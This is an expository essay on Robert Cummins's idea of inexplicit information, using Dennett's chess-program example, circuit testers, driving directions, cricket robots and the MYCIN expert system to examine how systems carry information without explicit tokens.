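# Inexplicit Information: What a System Can Carry in Its Control Structure and Task Domain

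## What it means for a system to have information it does not represent

Inexplicit information is information that a system has although nothing inside the system stands for it. The philosopher Robert Cummins named it in *Inexplicit Information* (1986). The standard example comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who in the late 1970s reported a chess program designer's criticism of a rival program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because early queen moves are usually poor play. The opponent can attack the queen with lesser pieces, so anyone who played the program could count on chasing its queen around the board. Yet Dennett observed that nothing the program represented meant anything like "I should get my queen out early".

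A *token* is a particular physical item with a meaning, such as the word "queen" chalked on one blackboard or a string of bits at one address in a computer's memory. Its *content* is what it means. *Mental Explicitness* (Steiner 2005) points out that tokens with the same content need not have anything physical in common. They can be made of ink, sand or silicon. A *program* is a list of instructions for a computer, and *run time* is the period when the computer carries them out. *Belief attribution* means describing a system as believing some proposition, usually to explain or predict what it does. In these terms, the puzzle is that the designer attributed a belief to the rival program and predicted its play well, even though no token in the program had that belief's content.

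On one influential theory, that ought to disqualify the attribution. The language of thought hypothesis, due mostly to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, treats thinking as the manipulation of sentence-like tokens in the head. To believe that it is raining is to have a mental sentence with that content in one's "belief-box". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* explains the box as a metaphor for the operations that a mind performs on belief sentences and not on others. Fodor's slogan was "No intentional causation without explicit representation", meaning that a thought makes someone act only through a token with that thought's content. Chandler (2000), in *On Being Inexplicit*, sets out how Fodor deals with apparent exceptions, by an analogy with water. People once called all sorts of liquids water. Chemists then found that H2O quenched thirst in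 all of them, so the impure samples count as water only in a derivative sense. Likewise, Fodor holds that the explanation lies in the tokens, and that an attribution with no token behind it explains nothing. Dennett disagrees, since his theory of belief does without inner tokens, and Cummins ends up agreeing with neither of them.

Cummins first sets aside cases in which a running system represents something that its program never mentions. He imagines a system called CHESS with a rule to construct the goal of deploying the highest-rated piece whenever a certain circumstance arises. The circumstance tends to arise early in the game, when that piece is the queen, so CHESS regularly constructs the goal DEPLOY THE QUEEN, although no line of the program contains it. For Cummins, what a system represents depends on what it constructs, or has in its data, at run time. He suspects that Dennett's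 real program was of this kind, and he finds the case boring because the attribution still depends on an ordinary token. He therefore stipulates that CHESS never constructs or uses any token with that content.

That leaves two ways to read the designer's remark. It may mean only that the program plays as if it had the goal of bringing its queen out early, which commits the designer to nothing about how the program works inside. Or it may mean that the system really has this information, in some sense that helps explain how it plays. Cummins pursues the stronger reading. He asks what gives the attribution its content when no token does, and how that content relates to the things the system does represent. He complains that Dennett's theory lets people make such attributions without asking either question. He develops his own answer through several versions of CHESS, in which the queen comes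 out early because of the order of the program's steps, the way opponents reply, or a rule that the program executes.

### Explicit, implicit and tacit

Dennett had already classified types of representation in his 1982 paper "Styles of Mental Representation". His definition of *explicit* representation, which Chandler quotes in full, requires a physically structured object, such as a formula or a string, located where it can perform its function in the system. The object must belong to a set of elements that has an interpretation, as words belong to a language, and the system must have a mechanism for reading it.

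In Dennett's sense, a system *implicitly* represents whatever its explicit representations logically imply. Spitzer (2016), in *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a system that stores "Eeyore is a donkey" and "All donkeys have ears". It implicitly represents that Eeyore has ears, even if it never draws the conclusion. A handful of axioms can imply infinitely many theorems, and Dennett uses a further label, "potentially explicit", for what a system could derive with its own resources. Chandler doubts that merely implied information can explain anything unless it is potentially explicit. That seems right, because a conclusion that a machine cannot reach makes no difference to what it does. The word "implicit" can also mislead readers of Cummins, who uses it in his own labels for information that follows from no stored premise.

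Dennett's example of *tacit* representation is the pocket calculator. When someone enters 2 + 2 and it shows 4, it has explicit tokens of the question, the answer and various interim results. If it looked up sums in a stored table, the entries would also be explicit representations, as Spitzer notes. An ordinary calculator has no such table. It codes numbers in binary, as rows of digits that are either on or off. In the rightmost column, one circuit comes on when exactly one of the two incoming digits is on, which gives the digit of the sum. Another comes on when both are on, which gives the carry. The answer is right because engineers wired the circuits that way. The calculator uses no stored rule of addition, and no such rule follows from anything it stores, because it stores no premises about addition. Dennett concludes that it represents arithmetic tacitly, rather than explicitly or implicitly,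 because its competence is built into its workings and shows only in what it is disposed to do.

Tacit representation is the least developed of the three notions. Spitzer remarks on this, and Chandler quotes Dennett's own concession that "tacit" had so far received only an "impressionistic, ostensive definition", meaning that he had pointed at examples. Examples do not show where the notion stops applying. The planets move in accordance with Kepler's laws and contain no statement of them, so perhaps they represent the laws tacitly. Chandler has Fodor raise this objection and answers that the planets' motion, unlike a calculator's addition, serves no function. Spitzer also relies on function, saying that the calculator's circuitry is designed to carry information about how to add.

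Function distinguishes calculators from planets well enough, but it works less well for the chess program, which presumably nobody built in order to expose its queen. Chandler, however, thinks the program's design was meant to bring the queen out early, and so he calls this a tacit desire. But the designer was complaining about a defect, and in two of Cummins's three versions the early queen is an accident. If tacit representation requires a function, those two versions contain none, yet we can still say something true and useful about what the program has got wrong. One advantage of Cummins's vocabulary is that it lets us do this, because he reserves "representation" for tokens and calls the rest information.

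### Information that may be false

In 1981 the philosopher Fred Dretske gave "information" a strict sense in which a system cannot have the information that something is so unless it is so. Smoke carries information about fire because fire reliably causes smoke. A fuel gauge carries the information that the tank is half full only when the tank is half full, and a jammed needle carries no information about the tank. As Spitzer explains, Dretske held that to represent something, a thing must also have the function of indicating it. Smoke does not represent fire, because indicating fire is not its function. A fuel gauge has the function of indicating the fuel level and keeps that function when the needle jams, so it can misrepresent the level.

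Although Cummins sees much merit in Dretske's usage, on which information must be true, he allows inexplicit information to be false. He discusses this decision in only a couple of sentences, but the chess program shows why it is needed. "The queen should come out early" is bad advice, so on Dretske's usage no program could have the information that the advice is sound, and the designer's criticism would describe nothing.

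Allowing information to be false raises a problem about what determines its content. On Dretske's account, the world determines this, because a state carries information only about what it reliably varies with. If information can be false, something else must determine whether a program has wrong information about queens, correct information about something else, or no information at all. Cummins answers that the rules a system executes and the surroundings it works in together determine the content. Whether they do has to be checked case by case.

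### What counts as explicit

If inexplicit information is whatever information a system has without a suitable token, then what counts as inexplicit depends on what makes a representation explicit, and Dennett's definition did not settle that question. In 1990 the cognitive scientist David Kirsh argued in "When is Information Explicitly Represented?" that ordinary intuitions about explicitness are confused and even inconsistent. According to Steiner, Kirsh thought that people take printed words as their model. A printed word has a definite place and a definite meaning, keeps that meaning when it moves to another sentence, and can be understood at once by a competent reader. These four properties need not occur together inside a head or a machine.

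Kirsh gave most weight to the last of them. His example is the cube root of 125. A reader has to calculate to find that this expression refers to 5, while the numeral "5" gives the number directly. Kirsh describes computation as the process of making implicit information explicit. His test is whether a system can get the information in *constant time*, meaning in a number of steps that does not grow with the size of the problem. Fetching an item from a known memory address passes, but searching an unsorted list for it fails because a longer list takes more steps. The result depends on who or what is reading, because a machine that stored cube roots at known addresses could fetch the 5 without calculating.

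Robert Hadley, also a cognitive scientist, replied in 1995 that Kirsh had not shown the ordinary distinction to be seriously confused, and that the new constant-time test was far too strict. It would disqualify virtually every English sentence, since longer sentences take longer to process, yet a written sentence is surely the first example of explicit representation most people would give. Hadley proposed definitions that classify most of the clear cases as people ordinarily do. Chandler notes that formulas of first-order logic, an obvious candidate for Fodor's mental sentences, also fail the test, but is not much troubled by this because Chandler counts information as explicit once a system has extracted and used it.

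Steiner objects to a wider family of views, on which explicitness depends on easy access. Kirsh seems to require a distinct physical token as well, while the philosophers Andy Clark and Hugh Clapin treat access as sufficient. Steiner argues that being accessible is different from being accessed. A fact that someone could recall in an instant plays no part in what they are thinking now, so a theory that calls it explicit fails to distinguish a stored disposition from a present state. The access test also fails in the other direction, because a specialised part of the mind can use a distinct token that the rest of the mind cannot reach.

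Hadley and Steiner have the stronger argument, though Kirsh was right that storage alone is not enough. A computer cannot use an encrypted file without the key. Dennett's definition already allows for that, since it requires a mechanism for reading. An explicit representation is then a token with a given content that the system itself can read and use at run time, whether quickly or slowly. CHESS, as Cummins stipulates it, has no such token for its queen policy, so reading speed is irrelevant there. The choice of test does matter for neural networks.

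### Weights and activations

A neural network is a computing system made of simple units joined by connections. A very small one might have two input units, A and B, and one output unit. Each connection has a *weight*, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next, say 0.3 from A and 0.4 from B. When an input arrives, every unit takes a temporary value, its *activation*, which in this network is 1 for on and 0 for off. The output unit multiplies each incoming activation by its weight, adds the results, and turns on if the total is above 1. Suppose it should turn on only when both inputs are on, like the calculator's circuit for carrying. With both on, the total is 0.7, so the output wrongly stays off. *Training* corrects such errors by making small changes to the weights. Here it adds 0.2 to each, making them 0.5 and 0.6. Both inputs together now give 1.1, which turns the output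 on, while either one alone still gives too little. The network now handles all four possible inputs correctly, so training stops. From then on the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with every input. The same is true of large modern networks, although they have billions of weights and their activations vary by degrees.

No activation in this little network means "come on only when both inputs are on". The network follows that rule because of its two weights and its threshold, and weights of 0.7 and 0.9 would have worked equally well. Chandler reports that many people don't want to count weights as explicit, because the system can neither assess what they hold as true or false nor reason from it. Steiner gives a different reason, which applies to larger networks, where each weight helps to store many contents at once and so has no single content of its own. On Steiner's view,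 a pattern of activation can be explicit if the whole pattern carries just one content, even if some of its units also take part in other patterns. By Clark's and Clapin's test, however, what a network has stored in its weights can count as explicit, because the network can use it easily and without a search.

It can also be unclear which rule a trained network has learned. Chandler discusses a network, described by the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky in 1988, that follows Ohm's law, by which voltage equals current times resistance. A network trained on a limited number of examples will probably match the law only roughly. One could credit it with tacit knowledge of the law, or of the slightly different relation it actually computes. Chandler chooses the law, because the network's function is to give answers that fit it. Cummins's usage also allows the second description, on which the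 network has slightly false information about circuits.

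## Constructed programs in which the order of steps or the surroundings carry information

It can be hard to say which rule a trained network follows. A handwritten program avoids that difficulty because anyone can read the instructions and see what each one does. Cummins argues from handwritten programs, most of them simple enough to describe in a few sentences. In some of them the order of the steps carries the information, while in others the information lies partly in the program's surroundings.

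### The circuit tester

Programmers say that control passes from one instruction to the next as a machine carries them out. Cummins calls information *control-implicit* when a system has it because its processing could only have reached the present step through certain earlier ones. His example is a system that looks for faults in electrical circuits. It reaches the instruction CHECK THE CAPACITORS (components that store charge) only after verifying the power supply. A system at this instruction therefore has the information that the power supply is all right, but its memory need not contain any token with that content, and the programmer had no reason to store one.

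Some invented numbers show how much information the order carries. Suppose that a workshop tests 1,000 appliances, of which 800 have good power supplies. All the good supplies pass the supply test, and so do 5% of the bad ones, which makes 10 out of 200. The program therefore goes on to the capacitors of 810 appliances, and 800 of these have good supplies. Bayes's rule gives the same result:

P(good supply, given the capacitor step) = (0.80 × 1) / (0.80 × 1 + 0.20 × 0.05) = 0.80 / 0.81 ≈ 0.988

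Before the test, the probability of a good supply was 0.80. If the two instructions are swapped so that the capacitors come first, all 1,000 appliances reach the capacitor step, and the probability there is still 0.80. CHECK THE CAPACITORS has the same wording in both programs and only its position differs, so the rise from 0.80 to 0.988 must come from the order.

The order also affects the diagnosis. Suppose that 10% of the appliances have a faulty capacitor, whatever the state of their supplies. A capacitor gives no reading if it is faulty or if the supply is bad, and the program diagnoses a faulty capacitor whenever it gets no reading. If the program checks the supplies first, 90 appliances give no reading. Eighty of them have good supplies and faulty capacitors, and the other ten have bad supplies that the check missed. One of those ten probably has a faulty capacitor too, so the diagnosis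 is right about 81 times in 90, or 90% of the time. If the program tests the capacitors first, 280 appliances give no reading and only 100 of them have a faulty capacitor, so the same rule is right about 36% of the time. An explanation of the difference has to mention that the better program has already ruled out most of the bad supplies when it applies the rule.

Ten bad supplies pass the test, and when the system goes on to check the capacitors of one of those appliances, it has the false information that the appliance's supply is good. Dretske's strict definition of information requires a probability of 1, so with a test that lets through one bad supply in twenty, the system would not have this information about any of the 810 appliances that pass. Cummins borrows Dretske's phrase when he says that the system's state "carries the information" about the supply, but the looser usage suits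 his example better because real tests make mistakes.

Cummins calls this type of information ubiquitous in almost every computer program. This is easy to confirm in handwritten programs. Before dividing by a number, a programmer has the program check that the number is not zero, and puts the division on a branch that runs only if the check succeeds. Nothing on that branch represents the number as nonzero, but the programmer still relies on it being nonzero.

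### Whether the current position is a token

One might object that a computer does record its place in a program. The program counter, a small store in the processor, holds the memory address of the next instruction. If CHECK THE CAPACITORS is at address 40, then the supply is very probably good whenever the counter holds 40. The 40 is physically present in the machine, varies with the state of the supply, and affects what happens next. Perhaps, then, it is a token that means "the supply is good", and the information is explicit after all.

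Whether the 40 in the program counter represents a good supply depends on how the machine uses it. The processor uses it only as an address, to fetch the instruction stored there. If someone adds ten instructions at the start of the program, the capacitor step moves to address 50 and the counter holds 50 instead. No other part of the machine needs to adjust, because none was using the 40 as a sign of a good supply. If someone reverses the two checks but keeps the capacitor step at address 40, the processor uses the number exactly as before, although it now has nothing to do with the supply.

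A different program could use a token. When a supply passes, this program writes a 1 in a memory location called SUPPLY-OK, which it reads before checking the capacitors. It tests the same appliances in the same order as Cummins's program and reaches the same results, but the 1 is an explicit representation that other parts of the program can use. A routine that prints a report for the customer an hour later can look up the 1 and print "power supply good". Cummins's program cannot do this. If its report routine runs after every test, whether the supply passed or failed, then reaching that routine no longer indicates that the supply passed. The two programs are also open to different faults. An electrical glitch that turns the 1 into a 0 will make the program with the token skip the capacitors of an appliance whose supply has just passed, but this cannot happen in Cummins's program because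 it doesn't store the result.

The program counter could become a token about the supply if someone added something to read it. Many systems record the counter's value when a program crashes, so that a programmer can look up how far the program had got. If the tester had its own routine that looked up 40 in a list and found the entry "supply verified", the number would have that content for the system. The program Cummins describes has no such routine, so the objection does not apply to it.

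A subtler version of the objection appeals to function, which Dretske required of any representation. The programmer presumably ordered the checks so that the program would reach the capacitor step only if the supply was good. Being at that step therefore carries the information by design, and Spitzer, who follows Dretske on this point, might well call it a tacit representation. Cummins can accept this, because he claims that no token in the system has the content, and the system cannot look up the stage a process has reached and reason from it. People may disagree about whether to call the stage a representation, but only one of the two programs can print the report either way.

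### The queen as a last resort

Cummins makes early queen moves control-implicit in a program whose design ought to prevent them, though he admits that it would be a very bad way to build a chess program. The program goes through its pieces in order of value, lowest first, and turns to a more valuable piece only if it has found no acceptable move with a lesser one. The queen should therefore stay on its starting square until the program needs it. But the designer of the routine that scores the moves was thinking mainly of the middle and end of the game, where aggressive play deserves a high rating, and so gave aggression a lot of weight. Aggressive moves are harder to make early on, so few moves score well at that stage.

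Suppose a move is acceptable if it scores at least 50. In the middle of a game, the best pawn move might score 30 and the best knight move 60. The program then moves the knight without considering the queen. On the fourth move, the best pawn move might score 15, the best knight move 30 and the best bishop move 40, while the rooks have no legal moves. The program then considers the queen, finds a move that scores 55, and plays it.

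When the program turns to the queen, it has the information that no lesser piece has an acceptable move, just as the tester has the information that the supply is good. Cummins describes the program as assuming, much too early in the game, that the other moves are not aggressive enough. The assumption is correct by the program's own scores, because no move by a lesser piece reached 50. The error is applying the same pass mark to the opening, where a quiet knight move that scores 30 may be excellent.

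Cummins says only that this "comes close to fitting" Dennett's description, and he is right to be cautious. On any given turn, the order of the steps carries the information that only a queen move will do now, but no step carries the general advice to bring the queen out early. That advice came from an observer who knew how the program tended to play. It is still useful to opponents, but a programmer trying to repair the program would find it more useful to know the order and the scores. Lowering the pass mark to 30 for the opening would keep the queen at home. Someone who took the remark about the queen literally would search for a line that favours early queen moves and not find one, because the program tries the queen last.

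### Directions to a house

Cummins calls information *domain-implicit* when a program carries it only together with the surroundings in which it runs. For example, he might write directions that take a visitor from her house to his. In some sense the directions carry information, right or wrong, about where his house is. But they need not contain a sentence giving its location, and the visitor need not form one on the way. The directions may use only left and right turns and counts of intersections and houses.

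The visitor cannot work out the location from just the directions and the position of her own house. Cummins calls the idea that she could "seriously mistaken", and a small example supports him. Suppose the directions are to drive north, turn left at the first intersection, turn right at the next one, and stop at the second intersection after that. In a town with regular square blocks, she drives one block north, one block west and two more blocks north, so she stops three blocks north and one block west of her house. Now suppose the town has one extra lane, which joins the western street halfway between the first and second cross streets. She again drives one block north and one block west, and turns right. But now she counts the lane as an intersection and stops at the one after it, having gone only one more block, so she is two blocks north and one block west of her house.

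A conclusion follows from premises only if it is true whenever the premises are true. The same directions and starting point lead to different destinations in the two towns, so neither destination follows from them. The visitor lacks a premise about the streets. She can get one by tracing the route on a map, or do without one by driving the route. That is why Cummins says the information is as much in the geography as in the program, and why it is not implicit in Dennett's sense.

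Cummins adds that he could also write directions from the visitor's house to Paul's, and that she could not tell whether he and Paul lived in the same place without following both sets. Suppose the directions to Paul's house are to drive north, turn left at the second intersection, turn right at the next one, and stop at the one after that. In the regular town, both routes end at the same corner. In the town with the lane, the route to Paul's house still ends there, because it joins the western street beyond the lane, but the route to Cummins's house stops a block short. Whether the two men live at the same corner thus depends on a lane that neither set of directions mentions. A visitor who knew that the streets formed a perfect grid could add up the blocks on paper and find that the two routes met, but that knowledge would already amount to a map.

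The directions can still be wrong. Cummins says that a visitor who follows them and arrives at the bus depot has every right to complain that he gave her the wrong information. Her complaint depends on both the streets, which determine where the directions lead, and Cummins's purpose in giving them, which determines where they should lead. If the town built the lane overnight, the same directions that carried true information about his house yesterday would carry false information about it today. A note of his street and house number would still be true. But the directions are short, and a visitor can use them without knowing anything else about the town.

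### Opponents who draw the queen out

In the chess program that corresponds to the directions, the opponents' play takes the place of the streets. Opponents vary, unlike streets, so Cummins makes the cases more alike by imagining directions that use parked cars as landmarks, such as "two lefts and a right, then the house opposite the blue Chevy station wagon". The visitor usually arrives because she seldom leaves before seven, and most people get home by half past six and park in front of their houses. Sometimes she ends up at the bus depot or the deli. The directions carry the information only because the neighbours have regular habits.

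This version of CHESS has tactics for gaining early control of the centre of the board. Most good opponents can frustrate these tactics, and the best can force a position in which CHESS can protect its knights only by bringing out its queen. CHESS plays the same way against every opponent, so good opponents tend to reply in similar ways and the queen tends to come out early.

Cummins thinks that "It thinks it should get its queen out early" is a misleading description of this program, because neither the programmer nor the machine thinks this, either as a general policy or when making a particular move. The early queen moves are an unintended result of combining tactics unrelated to the queen with the opponent's replies, which do involve it. He says that if anyone has the goal of bringing out the queen, it is the opponent.

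The description would also lead people to make false predictions. Against a beginner, the tactics for the centre would work, nothing would threaten the knights, and the queen would stay on its starting square. A program with a standing policy of early queen moves would bring the queen out against any opponent, and the version with the badly weighted scores would usually do the same. A few games against weak players would therefore help to tell the versions apart, even if their games against strong players looked much alike. The repairs also differ. In this program, the programmer has to improve the tactics for the centre, because a ban on early queen moves would only lose the knights.

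Cummins still insists that the flaw is in the program, just as the location of his house is in the directions. The comparison is weaker than he makes it. Both the flaw and the location depend on the surroundings, but he wrote the directions to bring people to his house, and that purpose entitles a visitor at the bus depot to complain. Nobody wrote the tactics to bring out the queen. An early queen move is a consequence of running this program against strong players, but it is less clear why it should also count as information that the program carries.

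### Keeping the notion within bounds

If every consequence counted, domain-implicit information would be everywhere. A stone released on a hillside comes to rest in a particular hollow, given the terrain, much as the visitor stops at a particular corner. If the stone carries information about the hollow's location, then everything carries information about whatever it will run into, and the notion explains nothing. Cummins offers no rule that excludes the stone. He remarks that, with a few degenerate exceptions, the information people attribute to any system is always partly in its environment.

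Robert Hadley, who had criticised Kirsh's test for explicitness, defined a broad sense of implicit representation that was meant to cover dependence on the surroundings. By this definition, which Chandler quotes, something is implicit in a system if the system does not represent it explicitly but it can be derived from a true description of the system's structure, using logic, mathematics and accurate scientific principles. Those principles may include ones about how an agent interacts with its environment. Hadley had in mind, among other things, the "smoothness" assumptions that some theories attribute to visual systems. A flat image is compatible with many arrangements of surfaces in depth. Because most surfaces are smooth, a visual system that works as if neighbouring points mostly lie at similar distances will usually settle on the right arrangement, without needing any token that means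 "surfaces are smooth".

Chandler's counterexample is an animal that a car has run over. From a true description of the marks on its body and accurate scientific principles, one could derive that the tyre was a Michelin 145 SR. By Hadley's definition, the dead animal would implicitly represent that model of tyre. The definition is too lax because it lets an investigator do the deriving, using any amount of science, and doesn't require the result to matter to anything the system does. Chandler points out that Hadley also wrote of a system's "success conditions" and of the features of its environment to which it is well adapted, and argues that the definition fails to capture this better idea.

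Chandler's own proposal is to count only the circumstances that some part of a system relies on to perform its function, an idea that grows into a theory of tacit belief. The visual system relies on surfaces being smooth, so that assumption counts. No function of the animal's body requires a particular model of tyre, and the stone has no function at all, so neither case counts. The directions rely on Cummins's house being at the end of the route, which is exactly the information he meant them to carry.

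Even this includes too much. The directions also rely on gravity and on the visitor's car starting, and it would be odd to say that they carry information about either. It helps to ask whether different circumstances would have required a different design. If the lane had been there, Cummins would have had to write "third intersection" instead of "second", but slightly weaker gravity would not have changed the directions. Chandler reasons similarly about calculators and the network that follows Ohm's law. If the laws had been different, the devices would have needed to give different answers to do their jobs.

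Under this restriction, the early queen move in CHESS no longer counts, because no part of the program has the function of producing it. But the tactics for the centre do have a function, and they can perform it only against opponents who reply badly. By Chandler's test, then, the program carries the false information that its opponents are weak, a conclusion Cummins does not draw. This diagnosis is better than the one about the queen because it explains both the games in which the queen comes out early and the games against beginners in which it does not, and it shows the programmer which tactics need repair.

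### Robots and crickets

The MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks built robots that depended on their surroundings by design. Earlier mobile robots had used their sensors to build an internal model of the world, and a central processor then reasoned about the model and the robot's goals. These robots could perform in highly structured places but not in ordinary, changeable ones. In his 1991 article "Intelligence Without Representation", Brooks described robots with no central model and several layers of control, each of which responded to the world on its own. Suppose one layer turns a robot away from anything close by and another drives it forward. In a corridor, the two layers together will steer the robot between the walls, although neither contains anything about corridors. In an open field, they would send it straight ahead.

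Brooks attributed his robots' success to the absence of a central representation. He was also unhappy with the suggestion that they represented the world implicitly, because their inner states differed in too many ways from standard representations and the state of the world largely determined what they did. Spitzer replies that any intelligent system must obtain and use information about its environment, and that whatever conveys information is a representation of some sort, so Brooks's robots tacitly represent how to get around. Cummins's vocabulary removes much of the disagreement, because it lets one agree with Spitzer that the robots have information about how to get around and with Brooks that no token in them has that information as its content.

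Brooks knew how his robots worked because he had designed them, an advantage nobody has with an animal. Female crickets find a mate by walking or flying towards the song of a male of their own species, even in complete darkness. The task seems to have three parts: recognising the song, locating its source and going there. In 2001 the philosopher Andy Clark argued, in a passage that Spitzer quotes, that crickets succeed without "anything really worth calling internal representations". Clark relied on the work of Barbara Webb, who had built a robot cricket to test how simple the mechanism could be.

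Webb and Harrison, in *Phonotaxis in Crickets and Robots*, describe a version of the robot with two microphones 18 millimetres apart. To imitate the air tube that connects a cricket's ears, a circuit delays the signal from each microphone and subtracts it from the signal at the other. The delay is 53 millionths of a second, a quarter of one vibration at the song's pitch of 4.7 kilohertz. At that pitch, a sound from the left comes through strongly on the left and cancels out on the right. At other pitches the contrast is weaker, and the robot locates the sound less well. Webb and Reeve, in *Robot Models of Cricket Auditory Behaviour*, report that when two songs of different pitch play at once, the robot consistently favours the one at 4.7 kilohertz, although it has no explicit frequency filter. Its information about the pitch is in the spacing of the microphones and the circuit's delay, together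 with the speed of sound in air.

The robot deals with the song's rhythm in a similar way. It has only four simulated neurons, two that respond to sound and two that make it turn. The connections between them weaken when signals arrive in quick succession and recover during a gap. A continuous or very rapid sound therefore soon has no effect, while with a slow one each signal fades before the next can add to it. Webb and Harrison played the robot bursts of sound at intervals from 18 to 82 milliseconds. It tracked those from 26 to 58 milliseconds, and most closely those from 34 to 50, a preference much like that of real crickets. The robot fails to turn towards songs with the wrong rhythm, without having a separate stage that recognises the right one.

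The robot even reproduced behaviour that some biologists had taken as evidence for a separate stage in which the cricket filters the sound on each side for the right rhythm before comparing the results. When a song plays from directly above a cricket and a steady tone plays from one side, the cricket turns away from the tone, towards the side on which the song is clearer. The robot did the same, although it does no explicit filtering or comparison.

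In the robot, whichever side responded first controlled the turn, so the model predicted that a small head start for the sound on one side would decide which way a cricket went. Webb and Reeve report that crickets did not behave this way when biologists tested them. Finer measurements also showed that a cricket adjusts its steering within about 50 milliseconds of each pulse of sound, even for pulses in the wrong rhythm, provided they come in the middle of a correct song. A single pulse has no rhythm, so this fast reflex cannot recognise the song. Webb and Reeve therefore gave the robot a separate recognition process, which releases the steering reflex when it detects the right rhythm.

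Recordings from cricket brains have since pointed to neurons that may recognise the song. *Sequential Filtering Processes Shape Feature Detection in Crickets* (Hedwig, 2016) describes a circuit in which one neuron receives a direct signal of the latest pulse and a delayed signal of the one before. The two signals arrive together only if the pulses are about 40 milliseconds apart, as they are in the song. The next neuron in the circuit, LN4, does not fire after a single pulse but does if a second follows at the right interval. Its responses closely match the rhythms that females approach.

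Activity in LN4 is a good candidate for a token that means something like "that is the song", although *Sound processing in the cricket brain* (2023) found that it stops matching behaviour when pulses are longer than normal. It is also unclear what reads the token, since *Response properties of spiking and non-spiking brain neurons mirror pulse interval selectivity* (2022) leaves open how the recognition circuit's output drives a cricket's walking. Clark's description fits pitch better, because Hedwig locates the pitch filter in the ear itself, where the membrane vibrates most strongly at frequencies close to the song's.

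The robot proved that a system can pick out and approach a cricket's song without any token for the song, which many biologists had not expected, but it could not prove that crickets do so. Cummins's programs are limited in the same way. They establish that the order of a program's steps can carry information, and that citing this information can explain why a tester's diagnoses are reliable or why a chess program loses its queen. They cannot establish how much of what a person or an animal knows takes this form, though Cummins sometimes writes as if they could, for instance when he says that programs largely specify the inexplicit information "that drives human as well as computer cognitive processes". Anyone can check such a claim about a program by reading its instructions, but checking it for a cricket took recordings from single neurons, and part of the answer is still missing.

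## Constructed programs that follow a rule without representing it

Unlike the versions of CHESS described so far, another of Cummins's versions contains a line with the instruction to bring the queen out early. Cummins argues that even this program does not represent the rule it follows. He classes the rule's content as a further type of inexplicit information, which a system has because it executes the rule. He leads up to this argument with a program for repairing appliances.

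### Two ways to think of the plug

The repair program, FIXIT, is an imaginary *expert system*, a program designed to match a human expert at some task. Programmers wrote such systems as sets of rules of the form IF C THEN A. The system keeps its current facts in a working memory, and whenever something there matches the condition C, it performs the action A. FIXIT would probably have a rule for checking whether an appliance is plugged in if it doesn't start. Cummins suggests that most people have no such rule, but instead have the goal of starting the appliance and the belief that it won't start if it isn't plugged in.

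Suppose a vacuum cleaner won't start. In FIXIT, this fact enters working memory and matches the condition of the plug rule, so FIXIT checks the plug. Someone who has only the belief that unplugged appliances don't start must recall it, realise that it might explain the failure, and adopt the new goal of checking the plug. They cannot deduce that the vacuum cleaner is unplugged, because a blown fuse would have the same effect. They need some general ability to work back from a goal to the steps that might achieve it, which Cummins calls means-ends analysis.

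He predicts that a system working from the belief will be slower than one working from the rule, and that the two will make different sorts of errors. He gives no examples of the errors, but some are easy to imagine. A person reasoning from the belief may suspect a burnt-out motor first and take the machine apart without noticing that it is unplugged. FIXIT will not make that error, but during a power cut it will check the plug because the vacuum cleaner doesn't start, even though a person who knew about the power cut would already have an explanation.

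As stated, the plug rule also has a flaw. If the vacuum cleaner is plugged in and still doesn't start, the condition keeps matching, and FIXIT checks the plug forever. In a footnote, Cummins restricts the rule to cases where FIXIT has not yet checked the plug, and adds a final step that writes PLUG CHECKED in memory. The circuit tester needed no explicit token of this kind because it relied on the order of its steps. FIXIT's rules have no fixed order, so it has to store a record of what it has done.

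Cummins reopened an old debate in artificial intelligence because he thought that the two systems differed in what they knew, since a system with the rule knows what to do while a system with the belief has to figure it out. Many people in the field would have said that both hold the same knowledge, one as a procedure and the other as a statement. Researchers had argued over which form was better, in what they called the procedural-declarative controversy, and had decided that it depended on what was convenient for the programmer. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott told his colleagues never to discuss it again.

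The belief also has uses that the rule lacks. Someone who wants to clean a blender's blades can infer from the belief that unplugging the blender will keep it from starting. The rule doesn't help, because it applies only when an appliance fails to start. If the two were merely different forms of the same knowledge, a system with enough time should be able to draw the same conclusions from either, but no system can derive the advice about the blender from the rule alone, however much time it has.

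### Rules without reasons in MYCIN

Researchers at Stanford University built an expert system, MYCIN, in the 1970s to advise doctors on infections. One of its rules was not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to a patient under eight. The rule exists because the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but MYCIN held no information about bones or teeth. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (Clancey, 1983) reports that when Clancey and his colleagues used the rules to teach medical students, their teaching program, GUIDON, could state a rule but could not justify it.

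MYCIN thus had the equivalent of the plug rule but not of the plug belief. It could rule out tetracycline for a six-year-old. But if a new drug settled in bone in the same way, MYCIN would have needed a new rule, while a student who understood the mechanism could have worked out the danger.

Clancey's experience with doctors partly supports what Cummins assumed about experts. Doctors often could not justify rules that they believed and followed, or justified them only slowly and tentatively, which suggested that they had not worked through the justifications when making decisions. Clancey also thought that a student who always reasoned from causes would solve problems inefficiently, as Cummins's prediction about speed implies. These are impressions from building a program, not measurements. Clancey also found that doctors did use causal reasoning when a symptom was highly unusual, or to check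 that a finished diagnosis made sense, so the experts had not simply replaced their beliefs with rules.

MYCIN also had information that no rule stated. Some of its rules checked whether the patient was over 17 before checking whether the patient was an alcoholic, so that the program would not ask about alcoholism in children. Clancey explains that this age test relied on the assumption that a patient who is not an adult is not an alcoholic, which was not written down as a rule. MYCIN did have a rule for a similar assumption, that a patient who has had no surgery has had no heart surgery. The assumption about alcoholism is false of some sixteen-year-olds, but a doctor checking MYCIN's rules would not have found a false sentence to correct.

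### A stored rule and an executed one

According to Cummins, a system can have the plug rule either in memory, as an item it can consult, or as an *instruction* in the program it executes. In the first case, he is willing to say that the system knows the rule. But the system applies a stored rule only if some instruction makes it do so. Cummins therefore regards instructions as more basic than knowledge in explaining what a system does.

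MYCIN contained rules of both types. It stored its rules for diagnosis as separate items, which its explanation routine could look up. When MYCIN asked whether a patient's defences against infection were weakened, a doctor could type WHY, and the routine would print the rule that needed the answer. The doctor could type WHY again to follow the reasoning through a rule about steroids to the identity of the bacteria. *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form* reports that the developers had trouble putting the choice of drugs into rules and first wrote it directly in the programming language LISP. MYCIN carried out those steps, but its explanation routine could not justify a choice of drug as it could a diagnosis. Clancey later rewrote this part so that MYCIN could explain it.

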